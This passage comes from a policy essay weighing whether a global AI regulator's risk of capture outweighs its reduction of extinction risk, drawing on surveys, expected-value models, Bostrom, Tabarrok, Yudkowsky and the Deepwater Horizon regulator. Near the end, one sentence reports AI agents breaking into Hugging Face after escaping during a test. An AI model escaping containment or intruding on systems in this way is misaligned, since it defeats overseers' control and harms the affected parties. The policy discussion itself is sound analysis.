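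AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The survey received 1,489 answers, but only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in what appears to be the same survey, a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

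The Forecasting Research Institute has collected lower estimates. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked about a less extreme event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The experts' estimates for extinction would presumably be lower.

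Some people who have worked at AI companies give much higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says it is about even, according to SMARTmania. He gave this estimate in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found participants through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

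These numbers measure slightly different things. The AI Impacts questions include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the responses probably overstate the risk of extinction itself. Still, the range is wide enough to change the model's answer unless *v* is very close to 1.

### Is permanent tyranny as bad as extinction?

Bostrom and Ord both count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom does so because it would destroy humanity's potential for desirable development, and Ord lists an "unrecoverable dystopia" alongside extinction. In the example where one capture in ten is permanent, the regulator leaves a 5% risk of extinction and adds a 1.9% risk of permanent tyranny. The total of 6.9% is still lower than the 10% risk without a regulator. If half of captures are permanent, the total is 14.5%, and the regulator is the worse choice under maxipok.

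Maxipok also has trouble with futures that are neither terrible nor very good. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that it assumes most outcomes are close to worthless or close to the best possible, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls "Dichotomy". This assumption might be false if a regulator is captured. Suppose the capturing government keeps a permanent lead in AI, and everyone else lives fairly well but never has an equal say in the world's future. Someone following maxipok might call that an OK outcome and prefer the regulator because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 90% to 95%. But if such a future is worth 0.6, compared with 1 for an OK outcome without capture, and the chance of capture is 20%, the regulator lowers the expected value from 0.90 to 0.874. MacAskill and Assadi's point about values, institutions and power becoming locked in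 therefore matters even for forms of capture much milder than dictatorship.

There are reasons to think that tyranny is better than extinction, though. Most people who lived under the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century presumably still wanted to live. A regime that looks permanent may also end, whereas extinction is irreversible. Even the thousand-year world government that Caplan worried about would be only a millionth of a billion-year future. By Parfit's argument, a tyranny would be comparable to extinction only if it lasted far longer than any government in history.

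A permanent tyranny could also be worse than extinction if it contained so much suffering that it outweighed everything good. Its value would then be negative. Suppose nine captures in ten end fairly quickly, while the tenth leads to a permanent future worth −5. Then *v* is 0.4, and the regulator is worth 0.836 in the example. The chance of that permanent future is only about 2%, but it outweighs a five-point cut in extinction risk.

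The likelihood of such a future depends partly on why a ruler would cause so much suffering. Dictators have mostly used cruelty to stay in power, so a ruler whose control was perfectly secure might need less of it. But a ruler could also allow suffering out of indifference. Governments already allow a great deal of suffering in factory farms, and a ruler with advanced AI could allow much more, possibly including that of AI systems, if they can suffer.

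The table shows the highest chance of capture at which the regulator would still be worth having, if it halved the extinction risk. The three starting risks are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from the December 2024 survey, treated for simplicity as estimates of extinction alone.

| Extinction risk without the regulator | *v* = 0.9 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0 | *v* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
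| 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 53% | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 25% | Any | 29% | 14% | 7% |

If *v* were 0.9, a researcher in the top quarter could accept certain capture, while one in the bottom quarter would need to be 95% sure that nobody would capture the regulator. A reader commented on Hanania's article that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This seems right for precautions with few drawbacks, but less so for a regulator with a 20% chance of capture and the same *v*. If that regulator halved the risk of extinction, it would be worth having at 17% but not at 2%.

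### Power without a regulator

So far the model has assumed that without a regulator nobody seizes a dangerous amount of power. But a company or government could win an AI race and dominate everyone else, so the model needs a chance of concentrated power in both cases. Call it *q₀* without the regulator and *q₁* with it. If the resulting futures are equally bad, the regulator is better when

(1 − *p₁*)(1 − *q₁*(1 − *v*)) > (1 − *p₀*)(1 − *q₀*(1 − *v*)).

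If *q₀* equals *q₁*, the capture terms cancel, and any reduction in extinction risk makes the regulator worth having. This holds whether the chance of concentrated power is 5% or 50%, and whether *v* is 0.9 or 0.1. The exception is when *v* is so negative that survival has a negative expected value, which would require *v* to be below −4 if the chance of concentrated power were 20%.

In the earlier example with a *v* of 0.5, the regulator made things worse, lowering the value from 0.90 to 0.855. If the chance of concentrated power without a regulator, *q₀*, is 10%, the value without one also falls to 0.855, and the two options are equal. Above 10%, the regulator is better, even though it roughly doubles the chance of concentrated power when *q₀* is just over 10%.

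There isn't a good estimate of *q₀*. In the closest forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. *q₀* should be much lower than that, because a country can become authoritarian without dominating the world, and can become democratic again. But the forecast suggests that experts don't expect political freedom to be safe if AI progress is rapid.

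How bad concentrated power is might depend on whether a company gains it by winning the AI race or a government gains it by capturing the regulator. The company might have no police force or experience of governing, while the government would already have both. But a captured regulator would still have other member states, some of which might resist.

### Could this argument justify anything?

With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, almost any policy can look worthwhile. If imprisoning every AI researcher had a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction, it would save ten million lives in expectation. A ruler who had captured the regulator could use this calculation to defend practically anything. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of enormous outcomes override all other considerations.

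The same worry came up in the online discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises Bostrom's case for global surveillance. A commenter replied that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism is an astronomical risk. The essay's author accepted that Bostrom was offering only one consideration in favour of surveillance, but saw the proposal mostly as a concrete example of what such massive expected values might justify.

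Advocates can answer that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Lowering the extinction risk by five percentage points would save, in expectation, about 415 million of the 8.3 billion people alive today, not counting future people. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines to save far fewer. Even halving the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk would save about 16 million people in expectation.

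This answer is good, but an advocate who counts only people alive today loses the main reason for treating a temporary dictatorship as almost harmless. Those 8.3 billion people would have to live under it, and the millions of free years afterwards would belong to others. It's hard to defend relying on a vast future to make capture look small and then setting that future aside to answer the charge of fanaticism.

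Opponents of a global regulator can be fanatical too. They could reject every international institution because each has a minuscule chance of leading to eternal tyranny. If tiny chances of extinction shouldn't decide whether to create a regulator, tiny chances of tyranny shouldn't either.

### Nobody has measured the gain

Survey respondents estimated how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much a global regulator would reduce that likelihood (*p₀* − *p₁*). That reduction depends on whether China and the United States join, whether inspectors find hidden chips, and whether anyone acts on what they find.

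Even *p₀* is uncertain. The risk without regulation could be higher than surveys suggest, because forecasters may already expect governments to intervene. Another of Hanania's readers points out that some optimistic forecasts probably include a chance that governments will ban or severely limit the technology. If so, those forecasts are not evidence that regulation is unnecessary. The Forecasting Research Institute's results are consistent with this. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe killed 10% of people.

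The extinction risk could also be much lower. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who says scientific claims have to be ones people can "prove or disprove". Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily make a pathogen that kills everyone. He compares it to building with Lego without instructions, because the temperature, order and environment all have to be right. These objections are a reason not to treat a median of 10% as a measurement, though they don't rule out extinction, and Xing's deals with only one route to it.

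In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that with so much at stake, people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there's nothing to worry about. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a weaker one to support a particular regulator, because one could equally demand very strong evidence that nobody will capture it. Bengio himself wants institutions that stop any person, company or government from abusing the power of advanced AI.

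People who can't agree on the gain can still work out how large it would have to be. With a 10% extinction risk, a 20% chance of capture and a *v* of 0.9, the regulator must cut the extinction risk to below about 8.2%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. That doesn't seem very demanding if both superpowers take part. If *v* is 0.5, however, even eliminating extinction completely would only break even, so someone with those beliefs can reject the regulator without knowing how good its inspectors are. (This again assumes that nobody would concentrate power without it.)

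### What delay would cost

A regulator that slows down AI also delays its benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

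In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never building it, unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

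A temporary delay is a more realistic comparison, since most advocates of a regulator want to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die each year while waiting for superintelligence. If the risk from AI starts at 10%, waiting increases life expectancy only if safety research reduces that risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points a year. On the same assumptions, a regulator that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would be worth a delay of just over two years. A 20-year ban that removed the risk entirely would be worth it only if the risk had started above about 38%.

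Longer delays tend to be worthwhile if people care less about years in the distant future, or are less willing to gamble with the lives they already have. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Even with these attitudes included, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Old, sick and poor people would generally benefit from a shorter delay than people who are young and comfortable.

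All of this counts only people already alive. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that if future people count equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The difference between that figure and two years comes almost entirely from whether future people are counted. His 2026 paper deliberately leaves them out, and he says it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Still, an advocate who defends a regulator by counting the 8.3 billion people alive today has to take seriously the harm that delay would do to them.

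Delaying superintelligence can be dangerous even if we count everyone in the future. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the one-time risk of building superintelligence with the continuing risk of other catastrophes. If pandemics, nuclear war and other threats besides AI add up to a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and superintelligence would remove it, a 20-year delay would add about two percentage points of risk. That would cancel two-fifths of the benefit of a regulator that cut extinction risk from AI by five points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. If that is right, a regulator that insisted on almost no risk could be too strict.

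Bostrom also worries that a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Officials might postpone superintelligence for one more year, then do the same the next year. If those officials are never very old or very ill, they will always have personal reasons to wait. Competition would normally end the delays, but an international body with broad discretion over timing might face none. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a timid regulator could cause one without being captured. The model above leaves out this risk.

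He doesn't think looser enforcement is an easy solution, because development could then continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He is more favourable to short pauses late in development, when researchers can study the system that worries them. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

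Bengio thinks that even if AI quickly doubled life expectancy, it wouldn't be worth risking everyone's death or the loss of freedom and democracy. He would prefer to find a cure for cancer "a bit later". If only life expectancy matters, a 10% risk of death is worth taking to double a person's remaining years from 40 to 80, because they can then expect 72 years on average. Bengio's position makes more sense if future generations matter too, or if people shouldn't gamble with everyone's lives. But because he wants to protect freedom as well as survival, his argument gives advocates of a global regulator a reason to worry about one that is likely to be captured.

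In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this, so he should have had more to gain than the average person from a cure for ageing soon, but he was more worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

### Refusing to trade liberty for survival

Some people would reject the trade even if they accepted all the numbers. They might prefer a 10% risk of extinction in a free world to a 5% risk in a world where a dictator could take control. This isn't obviously irrational, since many people have risked their lives for political freedom. A low or negative *v* can represent their preference in the model.

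A stronger objection is that no government has the right to make this trade for everyone else. If a regulator became a tyranny, most of the people living under it would never have agreed to that risk. But most people haven't agreed to the risk of extinction either. Someone who risks her own life for liberty has consented to the danger, whereas a government that refuses to regulate leaves AI companies free to impose it on children, foreigners, and anyone who would rather live under a dictator than die.

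Whether accepting the trade is wrong also depends on how much liberty the regulator would take before anyone captured it. If it had to monitor home computers as well as large data centres, ordinary people would lose some freedom even if the regulator stayed honest.

People also start with different amounts of freedom. A Norwegian could lose a great deal if a dictatorship captured the regulator, while a North Korean might lose almost nothing and would gain just as much from avoiding extinction. If everyone's interests counted equally, the average loss from capture would be smaller than the Norwegian's loss suggests, because billions of people already live under authoritarian governments. But the regulator might also help keep those governments in power, and their citizens would have no vote on whether to create it.

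## Could a captured regulator make extinction more likely?

A captured regulator could make extinction more likely than having no regulator at all. Merely failing to stop anyone would leave the risk roughly where it was. To raise the risk, the regulator would have to hinder people who were making AI safer, help less careful developers into the lead, or convince the public that somebody had dealt with the danger. Some critics of regulation expect this to happen. If they're right, advocates can't argue that capture is worth accepting for a lower risk of extinction, because the regulator would have raised that risk.

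In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that nearly all the harm from extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after its leaders had left office. He therefore expects governments to neglect the risk, as he thinks they have neglected public debt and climate change. He thinks they have stronger incentives to compete with rival armies and to protect well-organised groups. The blogger 1a3orn makes a similar case in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), using four short stories meant more as illustrations than predictions. Both essays are mainly about national regulation, and neither estimates how large the effects would be.

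A commenter on Tabarrok's post asked why anyone would then trust companies, which care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies consider the future more carefully than governments do, because an asset's price reflects what it will earn later. A farmer who is about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's price. The argument is weaker for extinction, because although an AI company's shareholders would lose their investment if everyone died, the share price doesn't include what eight billion other people would lose. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, and says only that nobody has given a good reason to expect governments to improve them.

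### Rules that get in the way of safety work

In one of 1a3orn's stories, an engineer wants to investigate worrying abilities in her company's new model. The regulator won't approve the model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, so her manager orders her to work only on fixing that. Congress wrote the rules before a major technical advance, and everyone involved knows they're out of date.

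Outdated rules raise the extinction risk only if they displace a better precaution, as they do in Alice's case. Even Alice might not have done better without the regulator. She and a colleague had already spent three months between them on the problem without finding anything dangerous, and many managers would have lost patience by then. A global regulator might find it harder than a national one to keep its rules up to date, because governments would have to agree on each change. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow only training techniques on an approved list, so even a safer technique would have to wait for approval.

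Compliance can also take up time that people would have spent on safety. Suppose that at the current pace, dangerous AI and a reliable way to control it are both ten years away. If compliance slows AI development by a fifth and safety research by two-fifths, dangerous AI arrives in 12.5 years and the way to control it in almost 17. If the fractions are swapped, the way to control it arrives about four years before dangerous AI. So the argument depends on which kind of work the rules slow down more, and nobody seems to have good evidence about that.

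Safety researchers could lose access to chips altogether. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The regulator refuses, but approves huge training runs by leading AI companies and by the defence firms Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Officials regard those companies as national assets, and the application forms suit their kind of project. One researcher complains that the regulator is supposed to reduce extinction risk. His colleague replies that it has procedures but no real goal, because it was created by a coalition whose members had incompatible aims.

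This would matter only if important safety research needed more computing power than the rules allow without permission, and if researchers inside the big companies couldn't do it. Other regulators have obstructed work that served their own purpose. In 2007 an American office that protects patients in medical research halted a study of a checklist because the researchers hadn't gone through full ethical review. The checklist had sharply reduced infections in Michigan hospitals. The office backed down a few months later after public criticism.

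Both essays also cite the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes American agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok says that oil and gas projects have exemptions from it that solar and wind farms lack, so a law environmentalists won in 1970 now holds back clean energy. He points out that many AI safety proposals would license models much as NEPA controls construction. NEPA is good evidence that a law can end up working against the people who campaigned for it. But the same movement also won the Clean Air Act of 1970, which greatly reduced air pollution, so NEPA isn't a reason to expect every such law to backfire.

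### Who carries on while others stop?

Governments might regulate companies but exempt their own militaries. Tabarrok's main example is nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian use while racing to build weapons. The United States had fewer than ten atomic bombs in 1946 and more than 31,000 nuclear weapons by 1967. He expects government control to slow AI overall but speed up its worst uses relative to other uses. The EU's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military purposes, and Trager and colleagues' certification scheme covers only civilian AI.

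Armies would also be free to build dangerous AI if there were no regulator, so exempting them from the rules doesn't in itself raise the extinction risk. The risk would rise only if the rules moved chips and researchers into military projects, or held companies back until a military project took the lead. The military project would also have to be less careful than the companies. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on Tabarrok's post, thinks governments might well be worse than companies at making AI behave as people intend. Another commenter replied that leaving companies unregulated wouldn't keep governments out, since the companies had already attracted governments' attention. The nuclear example fits this reply, because regulating power stations didn't lead the Soviet Union and the United States to build their arsenals.

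Strict rules in one country could also push development into countries that care less about safety. In 1a3orn's scenario, a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies. Some researchers move to India and Australia, China carries on, and within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but in the hands of people who are less worried about it. The safety research done in America in the meantime proves useless because the systems it studied were too weak. A regulator that covered every capable country would prevent this, but one that a government had captured might allow it again by ignoring data centres in that government's territory. Shipowners have similarly long registered ships in countries with light rules, and inspections in other countries' ports have only partly made up for it.

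In the last of 1a3orn's stories, a law forbids large training runs without a licence. This gets rid of the useful open-source models, so everyone has to buy AI from a few companies. Their profits double, and three corporations eventually make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. This sounds more like a route to tyranny than to extinction. It would raise the extinction risk only if the companies spent their extra profits on developing AI faster, and if the added danger outweighed the benefit of having fewer competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, having fewer competitors makes disaster less likely.

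*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* argues that governments are too incompetent and too beholden to special interests to regulate AI. In the discussion of the post, one commenter said that even regulatory capture would limit the number of companies building advanced AI. Another replied that leaving AI to a few companies was guaranteed to end in an ordinary dystopia. Both could be right, since capture by industry could make extinction less likely but the future worse if humanity survives.

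### The drilling regulator before Deepwater Horizon

Regulators can also reassure people who ought to be worried. The post about an unsafer world predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid recertification, and compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had the MAX certified as a version of a 1960s airliner, and two MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A commenter correctly replied that air travel is heavily regulated and extremely safe overall.

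A more thoroughly documented example is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated American offshore drilling until 2010. MMS also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue. In April 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people and spilling more than four million barrels of oil. The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in 2011 that politicians who wanted the revenue and companies that wanted quick permits had together pushed the agency to put safety second.

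MMS tried under several administrations to make companies manage all their risks, including those from contractors, under a single documented system. The industry opposed the rule, and MMS adopted it only after the disaster. MMS also proposed collecting more data on accidents, but companies complained about the cost and the White House budget office agreed with them. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses. MMS also still regulated mainly the company in charge of the well, even though drilling companies had handed much of the critical work to contractors.

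Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, told Congress that no regulation explained how to test whether a well's cement seal was holding, or what counted as passing. The Deepwater Horizon crew ran the test and judged it a success, although the result showed that the seal had failed. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by requiring companies to check for dangerous abilities without saying how to test for them or which results should stop a release.

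MMS had fewer than 60 inspectors for more than 3,000 offshore facilities, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Eight years after Deepwater Horizon, is another disaster waiting to happen*. It accepted a BP oil spill plan that nobody can have read carefully. The plan didn't discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout and listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals, according to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010). About six years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a consultant warned that the device meant to seal a well in an emergency might not work in deep water. MMS required no changes, and the device failed to seal the well.

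It isn't clear that the industry had captured MMS. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that the scholar Christopher Carrigan argues people have put too much blame on the agency's conflicting duties. He says the worst misconduct, which included accepting gifts from oil companies and sleeping with their employees, was mostly in the unit that collected revenue, far from the inspectors. But Time's *The Minerals Management Service* describes a pattern of accepting gifts in a Louisiana office that regulated rigs. Carrigan puts more weight on the demand for more oil from Congress, presidents and the public. If he's right, a global AI regulator could fail in the same way without a company corrupting anyone, because its member governments wanted more AI.

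But the case doesn't show that drilling would have been safer without MMS. The United States had a higher reported death rate in offshore drilling than Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia, which all had regulators too. Graham and Reilly concluded that the industry wouldn't reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight. MMS looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no regulation.

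There is also little evidence that approval by MMS made companies careless. False reassurance would raise the risk only if companies or politicians skipped precautions they would have taken without an inspector. The National Commission found that the industry's culture "succumbed to a false sense of security", but it blamed the long absence of major accidents and the large profits from deep water. Reassurance could matter more with AI, because politicians considering a ban might drop it once a regulator said the danger was under control.

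MMS's failures came to light because the disaster was survivable. Within months the government had adopted the delayed safety rule and begun to split up the agency. Governments might not be able to reform a regulator of superintelligence after a disaster, because the disaster could cause human extinction.

### How dangerous would a captured regulator have to be?

An honest regulator and a captured one had the same extinction risk in the earlier calculation. To separate them, let the risk be *h* if the regulator stays honest and *c* if somebody captures it. As before, *p₀* is the risk without a regulator, *q* is the chance of capture, and *v* is the value of a future under a captured regulator. The regulator is then worth having if

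(1 − *q*)(1 − *h*) + *q*(1 − *c*)*v* > 1 − *p₀*.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% without a regulator and 5% with an honest one, the chance of capture is 20%, and *v* is 0.9. If a captured regulator raises the risk to 15%, the future with a regulator is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.913, which is better than the 0.90 without one. If a captured regulator raises the risk to 30%, the future with a regulator is worth 0.886, which is worse than having none. The two options are equal when *c*, the risk under a captured regulator, is about 22%.

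In this example, advocates can admit that capture would make extinction more likely and still be right to want the regulator. A captured regulator would have to more than double the risk to outweigh the four-in-five chance of getting an honest one. But the result changes quickly if capture is more likely. The table gives the highest extinction risk under a captured regulator at which the regulator is still worth having. In the last column *v* is 1, which suits someone who cares only about whether humanity survives.

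| Chance of capture | Highest *c* if *v* = 0.9 | Highest *c* if *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 22% | 30% |
| 30% | 13% | 22% |
| 50% | 6% | 15% |

If capture is as likely as not and *v* is 0.9, a regulator is worth having only if it would prevent extinction almost as well when captured as when honest. If a captured regulator would leave the risk at 10%, the same as having no regulator, then the regulator is worth having only if the chance of capture is below about 36%. People who say the regulator will probably be captured but is still worth having therefore need to explain why it would continue to reduce the risk after capture.

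Outdated rules and paperwork alone seem unlikely to more than double the extinction risk, but a reckless military project that used the regulator to hold everyone else back might. The kind of capture therefore matters a lot. A regulator captured by companies would probably resemble MMS, with *c* near or below the extinction risk with no regulator. If a government captured it to build superintelligence first, *c* could be much higher, though it could be lower if that government was careful and no longer had to race.

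### Is the alternative even worse?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that people who want regulation to prevent extinction already know how badly regulation can go. They support it because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". He said he had told Ngo that capture was the most likely outcome, and that this made him seriously question whether their work was helping. He wants only AI regulation that he thinks would work, and he considers a complete pause harder to capture than something more complicated.

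Ngo objected to any argument that a policy is terrible but we have to try it because the alternative is worse. Kokotajlo answered that he had said regulation often goes badly, not that it was terrible, and compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The comparison is fair if extinction is likely without a regulator. Suppose the extinction risk is 90% without a regulator and 50% with an honest one, and the regulator has a 20% chance of being captured. Even if capture made extinction certain, the chance of survival would be 40% with the regulator and 10% without it. But if the risk started at 10% and an honest regulator cut it to 5%, creating the regulator would lower the chance of survival from 90% to 76% under the same assumptions about capture.

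Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of that starting risk. Kokotajlo guessed that even a one-year pause, around the time AI matches people in every area, would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Matthew Barnett pointed out that hardly any policy could achieve that much on his view, because his estimate of doom was not much higher than 10%. Ngo thinks people with estimates like these used to be natural allies but may not be any longer, because everyone else could see rules strict enough to satisfy someone who expects doom as a serious danger.

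He also borrowed a reply from Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment theorist, that if you think everything is doomed, you should try not to mess anything up. If the pessimists are right, humanity will probably lose whatever they do, so its best hope is that they're wrong. In that case, a drastic intervention could spoil a future that would have gone well.

Even someone who is very worried about extinction can have good reason to oppose a regulator. Suppose a pessimist is 80% sure that the extinction risk is 99% without a regulator and 98% with one. She gives a 20% chance to a more hopeful view, on which the risk is 5% without a regulator and 15% with one, because somebody will probably capture it. Weighted by how likely she thinks each view is, the regulator lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points on the first view and raises it by 2 points on the second, so she should oppose it. If she thought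 the regulator would lower the 99% to 60%, she should clearly support it. A high risk without a regulator isn't enough to justify creating one, because the regulator also needs a decent chance of working.

Another reply is that even bad regulation slows AI down. People who replied to the post about an unsafer world argued that licences would make training more expensive, and that the EU's AI Act would move money from making models more capable to audits and legal work. Delay is useful if researchers spend the time making AI safer. But a regulator captured by the leading developer would mainly slow down that developer's competitors. The leader might use its longer lead to be careful, as a sensible team would in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the regulator could no longer force it to.

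### Yudkowsky's case for law

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives the strongest version of the claim that humanity has no alternative. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. He thinks a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. He argues that shutting down a twentieth of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, because other companies would buy the chips and hire the researchers. A ban also has to work everywhere, in his view, because a superintelligence in an Icelandic data centre could kill people in America as easily as one next door. He would gather the expensive chips used for AI into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

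He accepts that this means using force. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, and diplomacy failed, he would have other countries destroy it with conventional weapons. He defends this by distinguishing force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. He argues that someone who knows the law and obeys it has nothing to fear, and that a ban on building superintelligence adds very little to what the law already forbids.

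Critics say that such a ban would need a worldwide tyranny, but he answers that people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about nuclear weapons. Governments have since greatly slowed the spread of those weapons without making everyone on Earth obey the IAEA in daily life. This is a good answer to the claim that a ban *must* lead to tyranny. It is weaker evidence that nobody would capture the body enforcing the ban, since the IAEA never controlled most of the world's supply of anything as valuable as AI chips.

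Yudkowsky's argument supports a regulator only if its ban works. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he calls anything short of a global shutdown "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". By that standard, a captured regulator that let one company or government carry on would be almost worthless. It could be worse than nothing, because whoever controlled the supervisors would have access to the chips they had collected. A corrupt or oppressive regulator would still do what Yudkowsky wants if it stopped everyone from building superintelligence, including whoever had captured it. A ruler might agree to that out of fear for his own life, but one who wanted to dominate the world would have a reason to exempt himself.

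Capture would also undermine the distinction between the two kinds of force. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that governments often use violence capriciously once officials get used to making exceptions to their own rules. If inspectors punished rivals and ignored friends, obeying the law would no longer protect anyone from punishment.

The case for accepting so much force also depends on how likely extinction is without it. Lawfare argues that the central claim of Yudkowsky's recent book with Nate Soares is unproven because it rests on open questions. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could lose a great deal from a captured regulator, unlike someone who shares Yudkowsky's certainty.

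Even an ideal law would need politicians to pass it. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to Yudkowsky, asks how a strict global regime could come about without a political movement behind it. Tabarrok worries about what politicians would do with that movement's success. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, his own "biggest nightmare".

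## Can the body be designed to resist capture?

Good design can make a global regulator much harder to capture, but most safeguards also make it slower, more prone to leaks or weaker at enforcement, and so worse at preventing extinction. Safeguards against capture by companies may also do nothing to prevent capture by governments. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has called for a world institution that would oversee AI independently of the companies developing it, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. If governments appointed its leaders, it might resist pressure from OpenAI but still give in to the US or Chinese government.

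### Limited powers and a protected budget

A narrow mandate reduces what a company or government could gain by capturing the regulator. The OPCW can inspect a chemical plant, for example, but has no say in who may sell fertiliser. Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten large companies able to afford the biggest training runs, which would leave most other businesses with little reason to lobby. But danger may appear outside the mandate. A body that could only limit training would have had no authority over the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they escaped during a test. Letting officials extend their own powers would close such gaps but defeat the purpose of the limit. A reasonable compromise would let them adjust technical thresholds quickly but require them to ask member governments for any new kind of power.

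Governments can also give rule-making, inspection and enforcement to separate bodies. The US Congress did something similar in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Internationally, IAEA inspectors report violations and the Security Council decides on punishment. Separation makes capture harder, because a company has to influence several organisations, and a government that fills the inspectorate with its own people still can't punish anyone. If each of three bodies has an independent 20% chance of capture, the chance that all three are captured is 0.8%. But if stopping a dangerous project takes all three, capturing any one of them is enough to protect the project, and the chance that at least one is captured is 49%.

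Even honest bodies may fail to act on each other's findings, as happened after inspectors caught North Korea breaking nuclear rules. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes that a government office pass warnings about AI to specialists who have already agreed on an emergency response, such as disconnecting a system from the network. This would recover some of the speed lost when one body has to act on another's findings.

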